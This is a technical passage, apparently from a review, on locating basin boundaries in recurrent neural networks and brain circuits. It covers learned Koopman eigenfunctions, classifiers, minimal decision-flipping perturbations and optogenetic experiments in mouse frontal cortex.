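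In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of rectified units. Eisenmann and colleagues often used networks in which only P of the units are rectified, which reduces the number of regions to 2^P. Their 15-unit decision network had P = 6 and therefore 64 regions, but P = 64 would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trained networks visit few of their regions, and the running time hardly depended on 2^P when the tracing covered only those regions. This shortcut is risky for a crossing test because a displacement can take the hidden state into a region that the network never visits by itself, where the restricted map would have no boundary.

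### Learning a function that is zero on the boundary

The method of Dabholkar and Barak does not require ReLUs or a saddle. It starts from the slowing near the boundary, where the inverse of the time needed to reach an attractor goes to zero. They look for a smooth function ψ that is also zero on the boundary and that grows at a constant exponential rate λ, greater than zero, along every path:

ψ(h(t)) = ψ(h(0))·e^(λt)

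If dh/dt = f(h), differentiating this equation gives

∇ψ(h)·f(h) = λψ(h)

where ∇ψ is the gradient of ψ. A function that satisfies this equation is a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the same requirement would be ψ(F(h)) = e^λ·ψ(h).

Such a function has to be zero on the boundary. A state on the boundary stays on it and typically approaches a saddle. If ψ were not zero at that state, it would grow without limit along the way. But f is zero at the saddle, so the equation requires ψ to be zero there, and a continuous function cannot grow without limit while approaching zero. Inside a basin ψ can differ from zero, but it then goes to infinity at the attractor. Most earlier work with Koopman eigenfunctions used negative λ, which makes them zero at the attractors and infinite at the boundary.

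The equation has an exact solution for the one-dimensional system dx/dt = x − x³. With λ = 1 it becomes

ψ′(x)·(x − x³) = ψ(x)

Dividing both sides by ψ(x)·(x − x³) and splitting the right-hand side into partial fractions gives

ψ′/ψ = 1/(x − x³) = 1/x + 1/(2(1 − x)) − 1/(2(1 + x))

Integrating both sides gives

ln|ψ| = ln|x| − ½·ln|1 − x| − ½·ln|1 + x| + constant

So |ψ| is a constant times |x|/√|1 − x²|. The equation does not fix the sign, and it allows different constants on the two sides of zero. Taking ψ to be positive for positive x and negative for negative x gives

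ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|

This is the quantity φ that the previous section used to calculate settling times, extended beyond the attractors. It is zero only at the separatrix, x = 0.

Near a saddle with unstable eigenvalue λ, the number c = w·(h − h*) grows exponentially at rate λ, so it satisfies the same equation as ψ. The linearised boundary is the flat surface c = 0. In effect, ψ extends c to the rest of the state space, and the true boundary is the surface ψ = 0, which can curve.

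For most networks nobody can solve the equation by hand, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to approximate ψ. They evaluate both sides of the equation at many sample states and make the average squared difference small. A function that is zero everywhere would reduce this average to zero while being useless, so they minimise a ratio instead:

loss = mean of [∇ψ(h)·f(h) − λψ(h)]² / mean of [∇ψ(h)·f(h) − λψ(h̃)]²

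where h̃ is a different sample, chosen at random. Making ψ smaller by a constant factor reduces the numerator and the denominator equally, so the second network gains nothing by doing so.

Even a function that satisfies the equation may give the wrong boundary. In the one-dimensional system, the constant on one side can be zero, which leaves ψ = x/√|1 − x²| for positive x and ψ = 0 for all negative x. This solution places every state in the negative basin on the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak saw such solutions when they trained several networks from different starting weights. To counter this, they add a penalty, the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance, which favours functions that are positive in one basin and negative in the other.

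A solution can also be blind to one direction. Suppose that x and y each follow the one-dimensional system independently, so that there are four attractors, at (±1, ±1), and the boundaries are the lines x = 0 and y = 0. If A(x) and B(y) are the solutions for the separate variables, then

ψ = A(x)^μ · B(y)^(1−μ)

is a solution for any number μ. With μ = 1 it depends only on x, so a push that takes y from 1 to −1 changes the outcome but not ψ. Dabholkar and Barak deal with this by training several functions on samples clustered around different boundary points, which they find by bisection. They combine the functions by taking a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of them is zero. To work out which basin a state is in, the analyst still needs the separate signs, since A·B is positive both at states near (1, 1) and at states near (−1, −1).

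The same family of solutions can produce false boundaries. In the worked example, φ(s) = s/√|1 − s²| is a solution for s, and 1/y is one for y. Setting μ = 2 gives φ²·y, which is zero along the line y = 0. That line passes through both attractors, so it does not separate their basins. The penalty on the mean would not exclude this solution if the samples were symmetric about the saddle, because positive and negative values of y would cancel. Running the network from a few states on either side of the predicted boundary would reveal the error.

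The choice of λ affects how well training converges, but in theory it doesn't move the boundary, because raising ψ to a power α changes the eigenvalue to αλ and leaves the zeros of ψ unchanged. Dabholkar and Barak used λ = 1 for a two-unit network and λ = 0.1 for a 64-unit one.

The infinite values at the attractors make ψ difficult for a neural network to learn. The UniReps post on the method replaces the equation with

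∇ψ·f = λ(ψ − ψ³)

so that ψ itself behaves like the one-dimensional system, with the value 0 on the boundary and ±1 at the attractors. If φ solves the original equation, then φ/√(1 + φ²) solves this one. The inverse formula, φ = ψ/√(1 − ψ²), converts a solution back. Between the attractors of dx/dt = x − x³, this squashing turns x/√(1 − x²) into x, so the network has to learn a straight line instead of a curve that shoots off to infinity at both ends. The boundary stays in the same place because φ and ψ are zero at the same states.

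Training took about five minutes for the 64-unit network on a machine with four graphics processors. The loss requires only the value of f at each sample, so the analyst doesn't need to follow slow runs all the way to an attractor. The method also works when the boundary contains no fixed points. For example, in the earlier system whose boundary is a circle of radius 2, the radius r follows the one-dimensional equation with r − 2 in place of x, so ψ = (r − 2)/√|1 − (r − 2)²| is a solution. However, the analyst must be able to calculate f anywhere in the state space, and Dabholkar and Barak offer no guarantee that a small loss means the boundary is accurately placed.

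### Reading the boundary from a classifier

If a system can be simulated or observed but its equations are unknown, the analyst can label many starting states with the attractor each one reaches and train a classifier to predict the label from the state. With two attractors, the predicted boundary is the surface where the classifier gives each a probability of one half.

In *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to classify states of the Lorenz system by basin, using parameters that give the system two stable resting states. The classifier assigned 97% of states to the right basin when the boundary was simple, but only about 88% when much of it was fractal. Even 97% may not be good enough for a crossing test. Most states in a large volume are far from the boundary and easy to classify, so the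 errors may be concentrated near the boundary, where the test needs accuracy.

*Generative Learning of Separatrices* adds a measure of uncertainty. In a two-variable example, it simulates 40,000 starting states and trains a classifier on the outcomes. It then applies the classifier many times to each of 160,000 new states, switching off a different random subset of units each time. If p_k is the average probability of basin k, the uncertainty is the entropy

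H = −Σ p_k·ln p_k

With two basins, the entropy H is largest, at 0.69, when the average probabilities are equal. The 10% of states with the highest entropy approximate the boundary. A generative model trained on these states then produces similar ones, and the analyst can start further simulations from them.

This approach has biases, several of which *Generative Learning of Separatrices* lists. Entropy is high near a boundary, but it can also be high where training states are sparse, so a gap in the data can look like a boundary. The classifier may also give a high probability to the wrong basin if the boundary is complicated and few examples lie near it. The classifier smooths out boundary details that are too fine for its architecture. If the training data contain more states from one basin than from the other, it tends to enlarge the better-represented basin. Predicted crossing sizes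 would then be too large from that basin and too small from the other, and an analyst could check the test results for this pattern.

The cut-off also matters, because keeping the top tenth of states always produces a band, however sharp the real boundary is. In a model of a chemical reactor, the result was least sensitive to the exact cut-off at the 97th percentile, which keeps only the top 3%.

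An average can hide large errors at individual points, as a comparison on the Lorenz system shows. Software that uses the known equations traced the reference boundary. Adding the generative model reduced a measure of the average distance between predicted and reference points from 3.05 to 1.58, and predicted points lay near 99% of the reference points. But the largest distance barely changed, from 20.9 to 20.58, which is more than the distance between the two attractors (20.1). A single stray or missing point is enough to produce a distance that large, but a displacement that ended there could still get the wrong prediction.

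The work recommends the approach for high-dimensional systems, but its three test systems had only two or three variables each. A grid like the one used for two variables, with 200 values of each, is impossible for a 64-unit network, and random samples would rarely fall near the boundary.

### Is the prediction independent of the test?

The methods differ in how much they rely on simulated outcomes, which are also what the crossing test measures.

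| Method | What the analyst needs | Main cost | Role of simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | A way to start the system from any chosen state | Several long runs for every boundary point | They determine every point |
| Linearising at a saddle | F close to the saddle | A search for the saddle and one eigenvector | Two runs label the sides |
| Backward tracing (Eisenmann and colleagues) | All the weights of a ReLU network with an invertible update | Up to 2^P regions to trace | A few runs label the sides |
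| Learned ψ (Dabholkar and Barak) | f at any state | Training a second network, for minutes in their examples | Bisection decides where to sample |
| Classifier | Starting states with known outcomes | Tens of thousands of runs, even with two variables | They are the training data |

Bisection is the method least independent of the test. If the analyst bisects from a base state in some direction and then tests the network from the same state in the same direction, the predicted size of the push needed to cross the boundary must equal the observed one. The comparison is a test only if the analyst fits a surface through the boundary points and uses it to predict crossings elsewhere.

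A classifier trained on outcomes can predict flips in runs it wasn't trained on even if the network has no attractors. Suppose the passive store from earlier, which has none, outputs the sign of x. Its output then changes at x = 0, and a classifier trained on the outcomes would find this threshold and correctly predict every flip. The classifier's success is therefore not evidence that the network decides by settling into attractors.

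Linearising would not give a false pass in this case. Every state of the store is a fixed point, and small deviations neither grow nor shrink, so there is no saddle and no boundary to predict. The attractor explanation is therefore more likely to fail when predictions are calculated from the update rule, whether by linearising or by backward tracing, which makes passing the test stronger evidence for it.

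Dabholkar and Barak's method uses outcomes to place its training samples, through bisection, but not in its loss. The previous section's random curves are therefore a better test than the line between the attractors, because they bend away from it. Centring the samples on saddles from a fixed-point search would remove the dependence on outcomes, though it might leave more of the boundary uncovered.

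## What have crossing tests found in trained recurrent networks?

In the trained networks where researchers have directly compared predicted and observed crossings, the two have agreed well. The most direct comparisons come from Dabholkar and Barak, who tested networks ranging from two to 668 units. They report the agreement in plots and in words such as "strong", without an average error, so it is hard to tell how often their maps would be wrong about states near a boundary. Other researchers have pushed the hidden states of trained networks and recorded changes in the output without first predicting where a boundary lay. Those experiments show which directions affect the output, but they provide much less evidence about attractors.

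### Networks small enough to draw

If a network has only two or three units, an analyst can draw its whole state space and compare the boundaries by eye. In a two-unit network trained on the one-bit flip-flop, the line where the learned function ψ is zero lies on the separatrix.

The three-unit network had learned the two-bit flip-flop and had four attractors. Dabholkar and Barak trained several functions on it, and two of these complemented each other, each capturing a separatrix along one direction. The two equal pushes described in the first section also came from this network, and only the one aimed using the separatrix worked. They illustrate well how a map can help aim a push, but one pair is too few to tell how often the map is right.

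They also tried the method on a model of gut bacteria in mice, which has 11 variables and isn't a neural network. Other researchers had fitted its equations to measured abundances, and it has five stable resting states, including one that represents a healthy gut and one that represents an infected gut. Dabholkar and Barak trained ψ on all 11 variables, then looked at a flat slice of the state space containing both of these states. They simulated a grid of starting points to find the true boundary in that slice, and the zeros of ψ lined up well with it. However, the slice covers only two of the 11 dimensions, so the comparison leaves most of the boundary unchecked.

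### Random curves in 64 dimensions

For the 64-unit network, Dabholkar and Barak used the random curves described earlier. If a and b are the two attractors, each curve has the form

h(α) = a + α·(b − a) + α(1 − α)²·p − α²(1 − α)·r

where α runs from 0 at one attractor to 1 at the other, and p and r are random vectors. Without the last two terms the curve would be the straight line from a to b.

The two-variable worked example shows what the bending achieves. On the straight line between its attractors, the true boundary, x + 2y = 0, and the wrong map's boundary, x = 0, both lie at α = 0.5. With p = (0, 2) and r = (0, 0), the curve becomes

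(x, y) = (1 − 2α, 2α(1 − α)²)

One bent curve is enough to show that the map is wrong, because the map still predicts a crossing at α = 0.5, but the network's outcome changes at about 0.656.

Running the 64-unit network from 100 points on each curve locates the true crossing to within about 0.01 in α. Dabholkar and Barak plotted these positions against the predicted ones, one point per curve, and reported "strong agreement".

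How impressive this is depends on how much the true positions vary from curve to curve. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies midway between the attractors. Let D be the distance between the attractors, measured at right angles to the boundary, and let σ be the standard deviation of each component of p and r. When σ is small compared with D, the true crossings scatter around α = 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.18·σ/D. If σ is a tenth of D, this is about 0.02, and a map that ignored the bending and always predicted 0.5 would look almost as accurate as a perfect one. If σ is half of D, the scatter is about 0.09, and that map would be visibly worse. An average error would therefore mean little unless the scatter were reported with it. A plot at least shows whether the predictions follow the true positions or only cluster around the same value.

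The one-bit flip-flop is about as clean a test case as there is. Agreement here shows that the method can locate a boundary in 64 dimensions. Agreement would be more surprising, and more informative about attractor explanations in general, in a network whose task didn't already suggest two attractors.

### A network fitted to mouse recordings

The largest network in these tests has 668 units. Other researchers had trained it to reproduce the activity of neurons in a frontal region of the mouse cortex during a decision task. The test of this network, described in UniReps, used the squashed version of ψ.

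The procedure was the same as for the 64-unit network, except that a binary search found the true crossing on each curve. The post reports "close agreement" between these crossings and the zeros of ψ. As before, the comparison is a plot of individual crossings, and the text doesn't quantify the error.

If a curve crosses the boundary three times, such a search finds only one crossing. If ψ were zero at a different crossing, the measured error would be large even though both positions were correct. The close agreement suggests that this rarely happened.

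What the curves test depends on the number of dimensions. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the bend at right angles to it affects where a curve crosses. That is one dimension out of 668, and the rest of the bend moves the state parallel to the boundary. With σ equal to half of D, the midpoint of a typical curve lies about 0.7·D from the straight line in a 64-unit network, but about 2.3·D in a 668-unit one. Such curves pass through states that the network may never come near while it performs its task. Success on them is a demanding check of the map, but it is less clear that it matters for the network's own decisions, which depend on the parts of the boundary that inputs and noise push the state towards.

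The comparison shows that ψ describes the fitted network, but that network may still be a poor model of the mouse. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted recurrent networks to recordings, then tested whether they could predict responses to optogenetic stimulation, where light switches neurons on or off. The fitting had not used any data from this stimulation. The generic networks that are most common in the field generalised poorly. Adding biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved some of the predictions on simulated data. A fitted network can therefore reproduce normal activity and still respond wrongly to a push, in which case even a perfect map of its basins would predict the wrong crossing sizes for the animal.

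### The smallest push that flips the decision

To find the smallest displacement that flips a decision, Dabholkar and Barak minimise |ψ(z)| + γ·|z − h|², as described earlier. The search works only if the weight γ is small enough. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies a distance D from the base state h, and that ψ falls steadily to zero on the way there with slope g. After a push of length r towards the boundary, the quantity to minimise is

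g·(D − r) + γ·r²

Its derivative is −g + 2γr, so the search stops at r = g/(2γ) if that is less than D. It reaches the boundary only when γ is at most g/(2D).

In the worked example, the function x + 2y is zero on the boundary, as required. Its slope is √5 and the shortest distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is 1/√5, so γ can be at most 2.5. With γ = 5, the search would stop at a push of 0.224, halfway to the boundary, and the decision wouldn't flip. An analyst who skipped the check might conclude that the map was wrong, when the search had stopped too early.

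Even a search that succeeds ends on the separatrix itself, so the push has to be slightly longer to flip the decision.

For the 64-unit network, Dabholkar and Barak measured the distance from a base state to three kinds of boundary point: the point that the search found, the point where the straight line to the other attractor crossed the boundary, and the points where the random curves crossed it. The search found the closest point, which they call the "shortest valid perturbation". In the 668-unit network, according to UniReps, the optimised push was also smaller than pushes aimed at the target attractor or at random points on the separatrix.

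This ordering is expected if the map is right and the search works, because the nearest boundary point is at least as close as any other. The ratio of the length of the push toward the other attractor to that of the shortest push is more informative. For a flat boundary, a push at an angle θ to the shortest route has to be 1/cos θ times as long. In the worked example, the push straight at the other attractor is at 63° to the shortest route, so it has to be 2.24 times as long. A ratio near 1 in a trained network would mean that the boundary is nearly perpendicular to the line between the attractors, so knowing the separatrix would help the analyst little. The published comparisons plot the lengths but don't discuss this ratio.

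A wrong map can also produce a push that is too short. If ψ were zero along a false boundary close to the base state, the search would find that boundary instead of the real one. The analyst therefore has to run the network from just beyond the point the search found and see whether the decision flips. If it does, the length of the push is an upper limit on the smallest crossing size, since the search might have missed a shorter one. If it doesn't, the map is wrong at that point.

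The search is a harsher test than the random curves in this respect, because minimising the objective drives the optimiser towards any place where ψ is wrongly close to zero. A random curve would pass through such a place only by chance.

### Pushes that the inputs can deliver

The shortest push across a basin boundary may be one that the network could never receive in ordinary operation, because its inputs act on the hidden state through fixed weights and can usually move it in only a few directions. In 2018, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi used excitability thresholds for the transitions between a network's attractors to distinguish the smallest push of any kind that causes a given transition from the smallest that the inputs can deliver.

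For a flat boundary the two are easy to compare. Let w be a vector at right angles to the boundary and c = w·(h − h*), where h* is a point on the boundary. The smallest push of any kind has length |c|/|w|. If the push has to lie in a particular subspace, such as the directions that the input weights can reach, then only the part of w inside that subspace helps. Calling this part w′, the smallest allowed push has length

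|c|/|w′|

In the worked example, w is (1, 2), and c is 1 at the base state (1, 0). The shortest push that reaches the boundary has length 0.447. An input that acts only on y would need a push of 0.5, and one that acts only on x would need 1. An input that acts only along (2, −1), parallel to the boundary, could not cause a flip at any strength. A memory can therefore be close to a boundary even when no input the network will receive can easily flip it.

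These formulas apply to a single instantaneous push. If an input pulse lasts for several steps, the network's own update also moves the state during the pulse, so the pulse may reach directions that a single push can't. Sussillo and Barak measured a threshold for this longer kind of pulse in their early experiment, in which they gradually increased an input pulse until the memory changed.

The restricted search suits experiments on brains, where stimulation can reach only some neurons. Dabholkar and Barak pose this problem for the 668-unit network. The analyst chooses which neurons receive an instantaneous pulse and looks for the pulse with the smallest norm that puts the state on the separatrix.

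The restriction can require a much larger push. If every unit contributed equally to w, a pulse to 67 of the 668 units would have to be about 3.2 times as large as the smallest push to all of them. Choosing the units with the largest components of w would reduce this factor, and if a few units dominated w, the restricted pulse could be almost as small as the unrestricted one. Experimenters could therefore test the map without reaching every neuron, by using it to predict which of two groups of equal size should need less stimulation to flip the same decision.

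### Checking a boundary without flipping a decision

Eisenmann and colleagues traced the boundary in a 15-unit network trained on a two-choice decision task. Handling 15 dimensions is an advance, because by their account earlier methods for tracing such boundaries effectively worked only in systems with up to about five.

They checked the traced boundary with the quality score described earlier, on which all four of their networks scored at least 0.76.

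The score checks the map by running the network from sampled states. It isn't a crossing test, because nobody pushed the network during a decision and compared the size of push that flipped the decision with a predicted size. A map can score well despite errors that a crossing test would catch.

Suppose a state lies at a distance of 1 from the saddle, and that the saddle multiplies deviations along the boundary by 0.9 at each step and deviations away from it by 1.05. If the traced boundary is off by 0.1, the state approaches the saddle for about 17 steps and then drifts away. At its closest, its squared distance from the saddle is 8% of the original value. A score near zero counts as success, and 8% is better than the 12% median that Eisenmann and colleagues report for the boundary of their Lorenz network. But if a base state's true crossing size is 0.3, misplacing the boundary by 0.1 makes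 the measured size wrong by a third.

An analyst could turn their map into a crossing test with little extra work, since each flat piece of boundary already gives the predicted size of the push needed to cross it. The analyst would take hidden states from real trials, push each by slightly less and then slightly more than its predicted size, and count the flips.

### Flips in a network without basins

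A push can change a network's answer even if the network has no basin boundary at all. Qian and Pehlevan analyse a memory task simple enough to show how this happens. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z, waits for a time τ, and then has to output z. With x as the hidden state, the network follows

dx/dt = −x + W·x + b·u(t)

and its output is c·x, where b and c are the input and output weights and W holds the recurrent weights. The task doesn't constrain the output at any other time, which leaves the network many possible solutions.

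Keeping the weights small favours a solution that stores z along a single direction in which the state hardly changes, which is essentially the passive store from the first section. Gradient descent from small initial weights arrives at something similar. Keeping the activity small instead favours a very different solution, in which the pulse enters a long chain of directions, each feeding and amplifying the next, and reaches the output direction around the time the network has to respond.

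Two units are enough for a miniature version of such a chain:

dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −y

A cue at time 0 sets y to +0.369 or −0.369 and leaves x at 0. The output is the value of x at time 2, which is +1 after a positive cue and −1 after a negative one, and its sign is the decision. At time 1 the state (x, y) is (1.36, 0.136) after a positive cue and (−1.36, −0.136) after a negative one. x therefore accounts for 99% of the variance between the two kinds of trial, and a plot of principal components would show two clusters separated almost entirely along x.

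A push to y nevertheless has much more influence for most of the delay. A state (x, y) at time t leads to the final output

e^−(2−t)·(x + 10(2 − t)·y)

so the effect of a push on y, relative to the same push on x, is 10 times the time remaining. The table gives the push that brings the output to zero in a trial with a positive cue. Any longer push in the same direction flips the decision.

| Time of the push | Push needed on x alone | Push needed on y alone |
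|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.48 | −0.30 |
| 1.0 | −2.72 | −0.27 |
| 1.5 | −1.65 | −0.33 |
| 1.9 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

These thresholds are as sharp as any crossing size, but the network has no basin boundary. Its only resting state is (0, 0), and every state eventually decays to it. The state (1, −0.15) leads to a negative output at time 1 but a positive one at time 1.5. Under an attractor explanation with constant input, the state alone would determine the final decision, regardless of when during the delay the network reached it. Placing the network in the same state at several different times checks for this and adds little work to a crossing test.

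In the larger networks they optimised for low activity, Qian and Pehlevan also found that the directions in which activity varied most were not those in which a small push changed the output most. The activity occupied only a few dimensions even when the recurrent weights used many, so recordings of activity alone wouldn't have revealed the structure. An analyst who pushes only along the leading principal components could miss the directions in which the network is easiest to flip.

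Noise limits how far training can take this. The vector that measures the effect of a small push on the output also measures how strongly random disturbances reach it. If q(t) is that vector when a time t remains, and the noise in each unit has strength σ, the variance of the output is

σ²·∫|q(t)|² dt

with the integral running from 0 to τ. For the miniature chain with τ = 2, this is about 19.5·σ². For the passive store it is 2·σ². The chain is nearly ten times as sensitive, and for the same reason that a small push on y can flip it. Qian and Pehlevan show that low activity and resistance to noise generally pull against each other in these networks.

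Their pushes during the delay of the left-or-right task, described in the section on method, extend the question to nonlinear networks. They varied how strongly training favoured low activity and resistance to noise, looking for the settings that best reproduced a pattern in mouse frontal cortex, where directions with little variance affect behaviour more than their variance would suggest. Training for resistance to noise with an intermediate pressure towards low activity came closest. They didn't predict how large a push would have to be to cross a separatrix, so the flip rates can't establish whether any particular flip happened because the state had crossed one.

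### Choosing a push by its effect on the output

Researchers often choose a push by calculating which small change would affect the output most. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* does this for networks fitted to recordings, using the gradient of the movement readout with respect to each unit's input. It proposes that experimenters could use the most sensitive directions to guide light stimulation and bias an animal's behaviour during recording.

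Such a push doesn't require a map of the basins, and its success isn't evidence that basins exist. In the linear chain above, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of a push of any size.

In a network that settles into attractors, the gradient of the final output can be almost useless. Small pushes fade as the state returns to its attractor, so the gradient is close to zero even when a larger push would flip the decision. For example, in dx/dt = x − x³, a state that starts at 0.5 ends up near +1. After five units of time, the gradient of the final value with respect to the starting value is about 0.0004. Based on that gradient, a push of −0.6 would lower the final value by about 0.0002. The push actually lowers it by about 2, because the state crosses the separatrix at 0 and settles near −1.

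The function ψ = x/√(1 − x²) remains informative at the same state. Its value at 0.5 is 0.577 and its slope is 1.54, so dividing the value by the slope gives a rough crossing size of 0.375. This is a quarter less than the true size of 0.5, but unlike the gradient of the output, it shows that a boundary is nearby and in which direction it lies.

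## What have crossing tests found in brain circuits?

In the frontal cortex of mice, a brief disturbance during a decision usually fades, and the activity continues towards the original choice. Occasionally the activity switches to the other choice, and the mouse makes the wrong response. These two outcomes are good evidence that a boundary separates the choices, but they are little help in locating it, because experimenters can't yet push a brain's state a chosen distance in a chosen direction. The detailed results on direction come from networks fitted to recordings.

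### Why the test is harder in an animal

Unlike the analyst of a trained network, an experimenter working on a living brain does not have the update rule F or the full hidden state, and cannot set that state to any value they choose.

The first difficulty is that researchers have to infer F from recordings, and many different rules can fit recordings of normal activity. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (2014), Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues studied the circuit that holds a zebrafish's eyes in position. They found "a plethora" of models that could account for it, differing in how strongly the neurons excite and inhibit each other.

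Recordings also cover few neurons at a time. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, used 7,884 neurons from the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area that mice need to keep a planned lick in memory. The recordings came from 176 sessions with 28 mice, an average of about 45 neurons per session. Researchers can pool neurons from different sessions by averaging their activity over trials, but the pooled state never occurred in any single brain.

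The hidden state also extends beyond the recorded area. ALM exchanges signals with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing the motor thalamus almost completely abolished ALM activity. If only ALM is disturbed, the rest of the circuit may therefore restore the old decision, as untouched memory cells can in a trained network.

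Finally, light gives experimenters only rough control over how the state moves. It acts on groups of neurons, so the direction of the push depends on which neurons respond to it. To silence an area, experimenters often excite its inhibitory neurons. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* simulated this by driving 60% of the inhibitory neurons in a model circuit for 400 milliseconds, and many of the driven neurons fired less because of how the circuit reacted. Firing rates also can't fall below zero, so silencing a neuron that fires 4 times a second removes only 4 spikes per second, however bright the light. A push in one direction may therefore be possible when the opposite push is not.

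### Return or switch

Inagaki and colleagues published the central experiment in *Nature* in 2019. A cue signaled whether the mouse should lick left or right, and the mouse had to wait through a delay before responding. During the delay, the researchers used light to briefly disturb activity in ALM. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, the activity either recovered rapidly along the axis that separates the two choices or, occasionally, switched sides. Incorrect licks followed the switches, which links the change in neural activity to the animal's decision.

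The main rival explanation is a continuous integrator, a circuit that adds up its input and holds the total. Between inputs, it behaves like the passive store from the first section. Alternatively, another brain area may set a single target and pull the activity towards it. The table compares the simplest form of each explanation: dx/dt = 0 for the integrator, dx/dt = 1 − x for the single target, and dx/dt = x − x³ for two attractors. Every run starts at x = 1.

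| Push | Integrator ends at | Single target ends at | Two attractors end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.2 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1.6 | −0.6 | 1 | −1 |

If the mouse licks according to the sign of x, the same push flips its choice in both the integrator and the two-attractor circuit, so only the recorded activity can distinguish them. An integrator would keep whatever shift the light produced, so both the rapid recovery and the discrete jump to the other side are evidence against it.

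Recovery alone would be weaker evidence of two basins. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* explains it as feedback through the thalamus removing errors in the activity, but only in the directions that will affect the coming movement. Such a circuit would recover selectively after silencing, as experiments on mice have found, without needing two basins. The switches are harder to explain this way, unless the disturbance also changes the target in whichever area supplies it. A basin boundary could then still exist, but it would belong to the larger circuit and not to ALM alone.

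ALM activity also ramps up during the delay, whereas a state at a fixed attractor would not change. *Embodied sensorimotor control* therefore favours discrete attractors driven by an external input. A map of such a circuit would have to include that input.

This evidence applies only to the choice task. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) studied 48 mice trained to adjust when they licked. It reports integrator dynamics in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, with ramping activity that works as an adjustable timer. ALM may therefore settle into discrete states in one task and integrate in another.

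### From existence to location

In principle, pushes of different sizes could also locate the boundary. The push size needed to cross it would lie between the largest push after which the activity returns and the smallest after which it switches, as when bisecting push sizes in a trained network. This works only if all the pushes start from the same state and go in the same direction.

In an animal, the same flash of light acts on a different starting state in every trial. In the two-variable worked example, after a push of 0.4 at right angles to the boundary, a state that started at (1, 0.3) would return to its original attractor, but one that started at (1, −0.3) would switch to another. An experimenter who recorded only x might attribute the difference to chance. Under these conditions, a boundary should produce a mixture of returns and switches, but the proportion of switches depends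 on the spread of starting states as well as on the boundary's position.

To measure a crossing size, the experimenter has to record the state just after the light goes off and compare it with the state that the undisturbed trial would have reached. That comparison state is estimated from other trials, so any error in the estimate also affects the crossing size. The brightness of the light can't be used as a measure of distance instead, because doubling it may activate different neurons or leave already silent neurons unchanged.

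For a proper crossing test, the experimenter would also need to predict the boundary from a fitted model, such as the 668-unit network, and check that prediction by stimulating the animal's brain.

### The same stimulus at different times

Varying the timing of a push is another way to test for a boundary. If the state moves away from the boundary as the decision forms, the same push should have less effect when it comes later. Suppose that a cue leaves x at 0.2 and x then follows dx/dt = x − x³, which has a boundary at 0. A push of −0.5 flips the outcome during the first 1.04 units of time, while x is still below 0.5. After that, the push leaves x above 0, and x still settles at +1.

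Finkelstein and colleagues reported a change of this kind in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2021. Mice had to hold a decision during a delay while distracting stimuli arrived, and the distractors had less influence on the choice as the delay went on. The researchers fitted a recurrent network to the recordings and attributed this loss of influence to attractor dynamics in the frontal cortex.

Either a growing distance from the boundary or a weaker input would explain this result. If the distractor's signal shrank by half on its way to the frontal cortex, or arrived in a direction parallel to the boundary, it would be just as unlikely to change the choice, even if the state had not moved away from the boundary. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter has to measure how far the distractor moves the state in the frontal cortex, both early and late in the delay.

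An experiment on rats suggests that the input's influence on the state can change. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, rats judged a series of sound pulses while electrodes recorded hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum. At first the sounds dominated the activity. Later the circuit's own dynamics dominated, and the activity moved in a direction largely perpendicular to the earlier one. A model fitted to the activity estimated when the rat committed to a choice in each trial, and sounds after that time no longer affected the choice. The commitment time varied widely between trials, so averaging the trials at fixed times would make a sudden loss of influence look gradual.

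### Pushes in a network fitted to ALM

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues avoided the problems of stimulation by fitting a network to ALM recordings and pushing the network's state instead of the brain's. The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. Each unit in the network stands for one recorded neuron, but the units influence each other through only about ten directions in the state space.

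Three of these are coding directions, which best separate the two kinds of trial in the recordings. The first separates them during the tone, the second (the choice direction) late in the delay, and the third during the response. The others are residual directions, which are at right angles to the coding directions, and activity along them differs little between left and right trials. A network with only three directions explained nearly 90% of the variance, but its directions lay on average about 80° away from the coding directions in the data. Adding residual directions raised the explained variance only to 97% but brought the network's coding directions much closer to those in the data.

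They then gave the network 100-millisecond pulses along each direction, at different times in the delay and with strengths from −15 to 15. They left out the go cue and let the network run until 0.9 seconds after the cue would have come. They counted a disturbed trial as a flip only if it ended close to the opposite choice, within a quarter of the gap between the two, a rule that Qian and Pehlevan later adapted. Because the fitted network runs on without a go cue, this rule in effect tests whether the state has come close to the other attractor, though only along one direction.

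Pulses along the choice direction moved the state away, but it then came back, except late in the delay, when the network became more sensitive to these pulses. Strong enough pulses along a few residual directions reliably flipped the choice, although each of these directions accounted for only 1–4% of the variance in activity. Pulses of comparable strength in random directions outside the ten had no effect, so disturbance alone did not explain the flips.

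These flips are not evidence against attractors. Without a go cue, the network settles into one of two end states, and small deviations from them died away in all 48 networks tested. In trials where the experimenters delayed the go cue to 1.8 seconds, the recorded activity had also levelled off by 1.2 seconds, as the fitted network predicted. The network thus has basins, unlike the linear chain in the previous section, which also flipped in a low-variance direction.

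A version of the worked example with stronger coupling shows how both results can hold at once:

dx/dt = x + 20y − (x + 10y)³

dy/dt = −y

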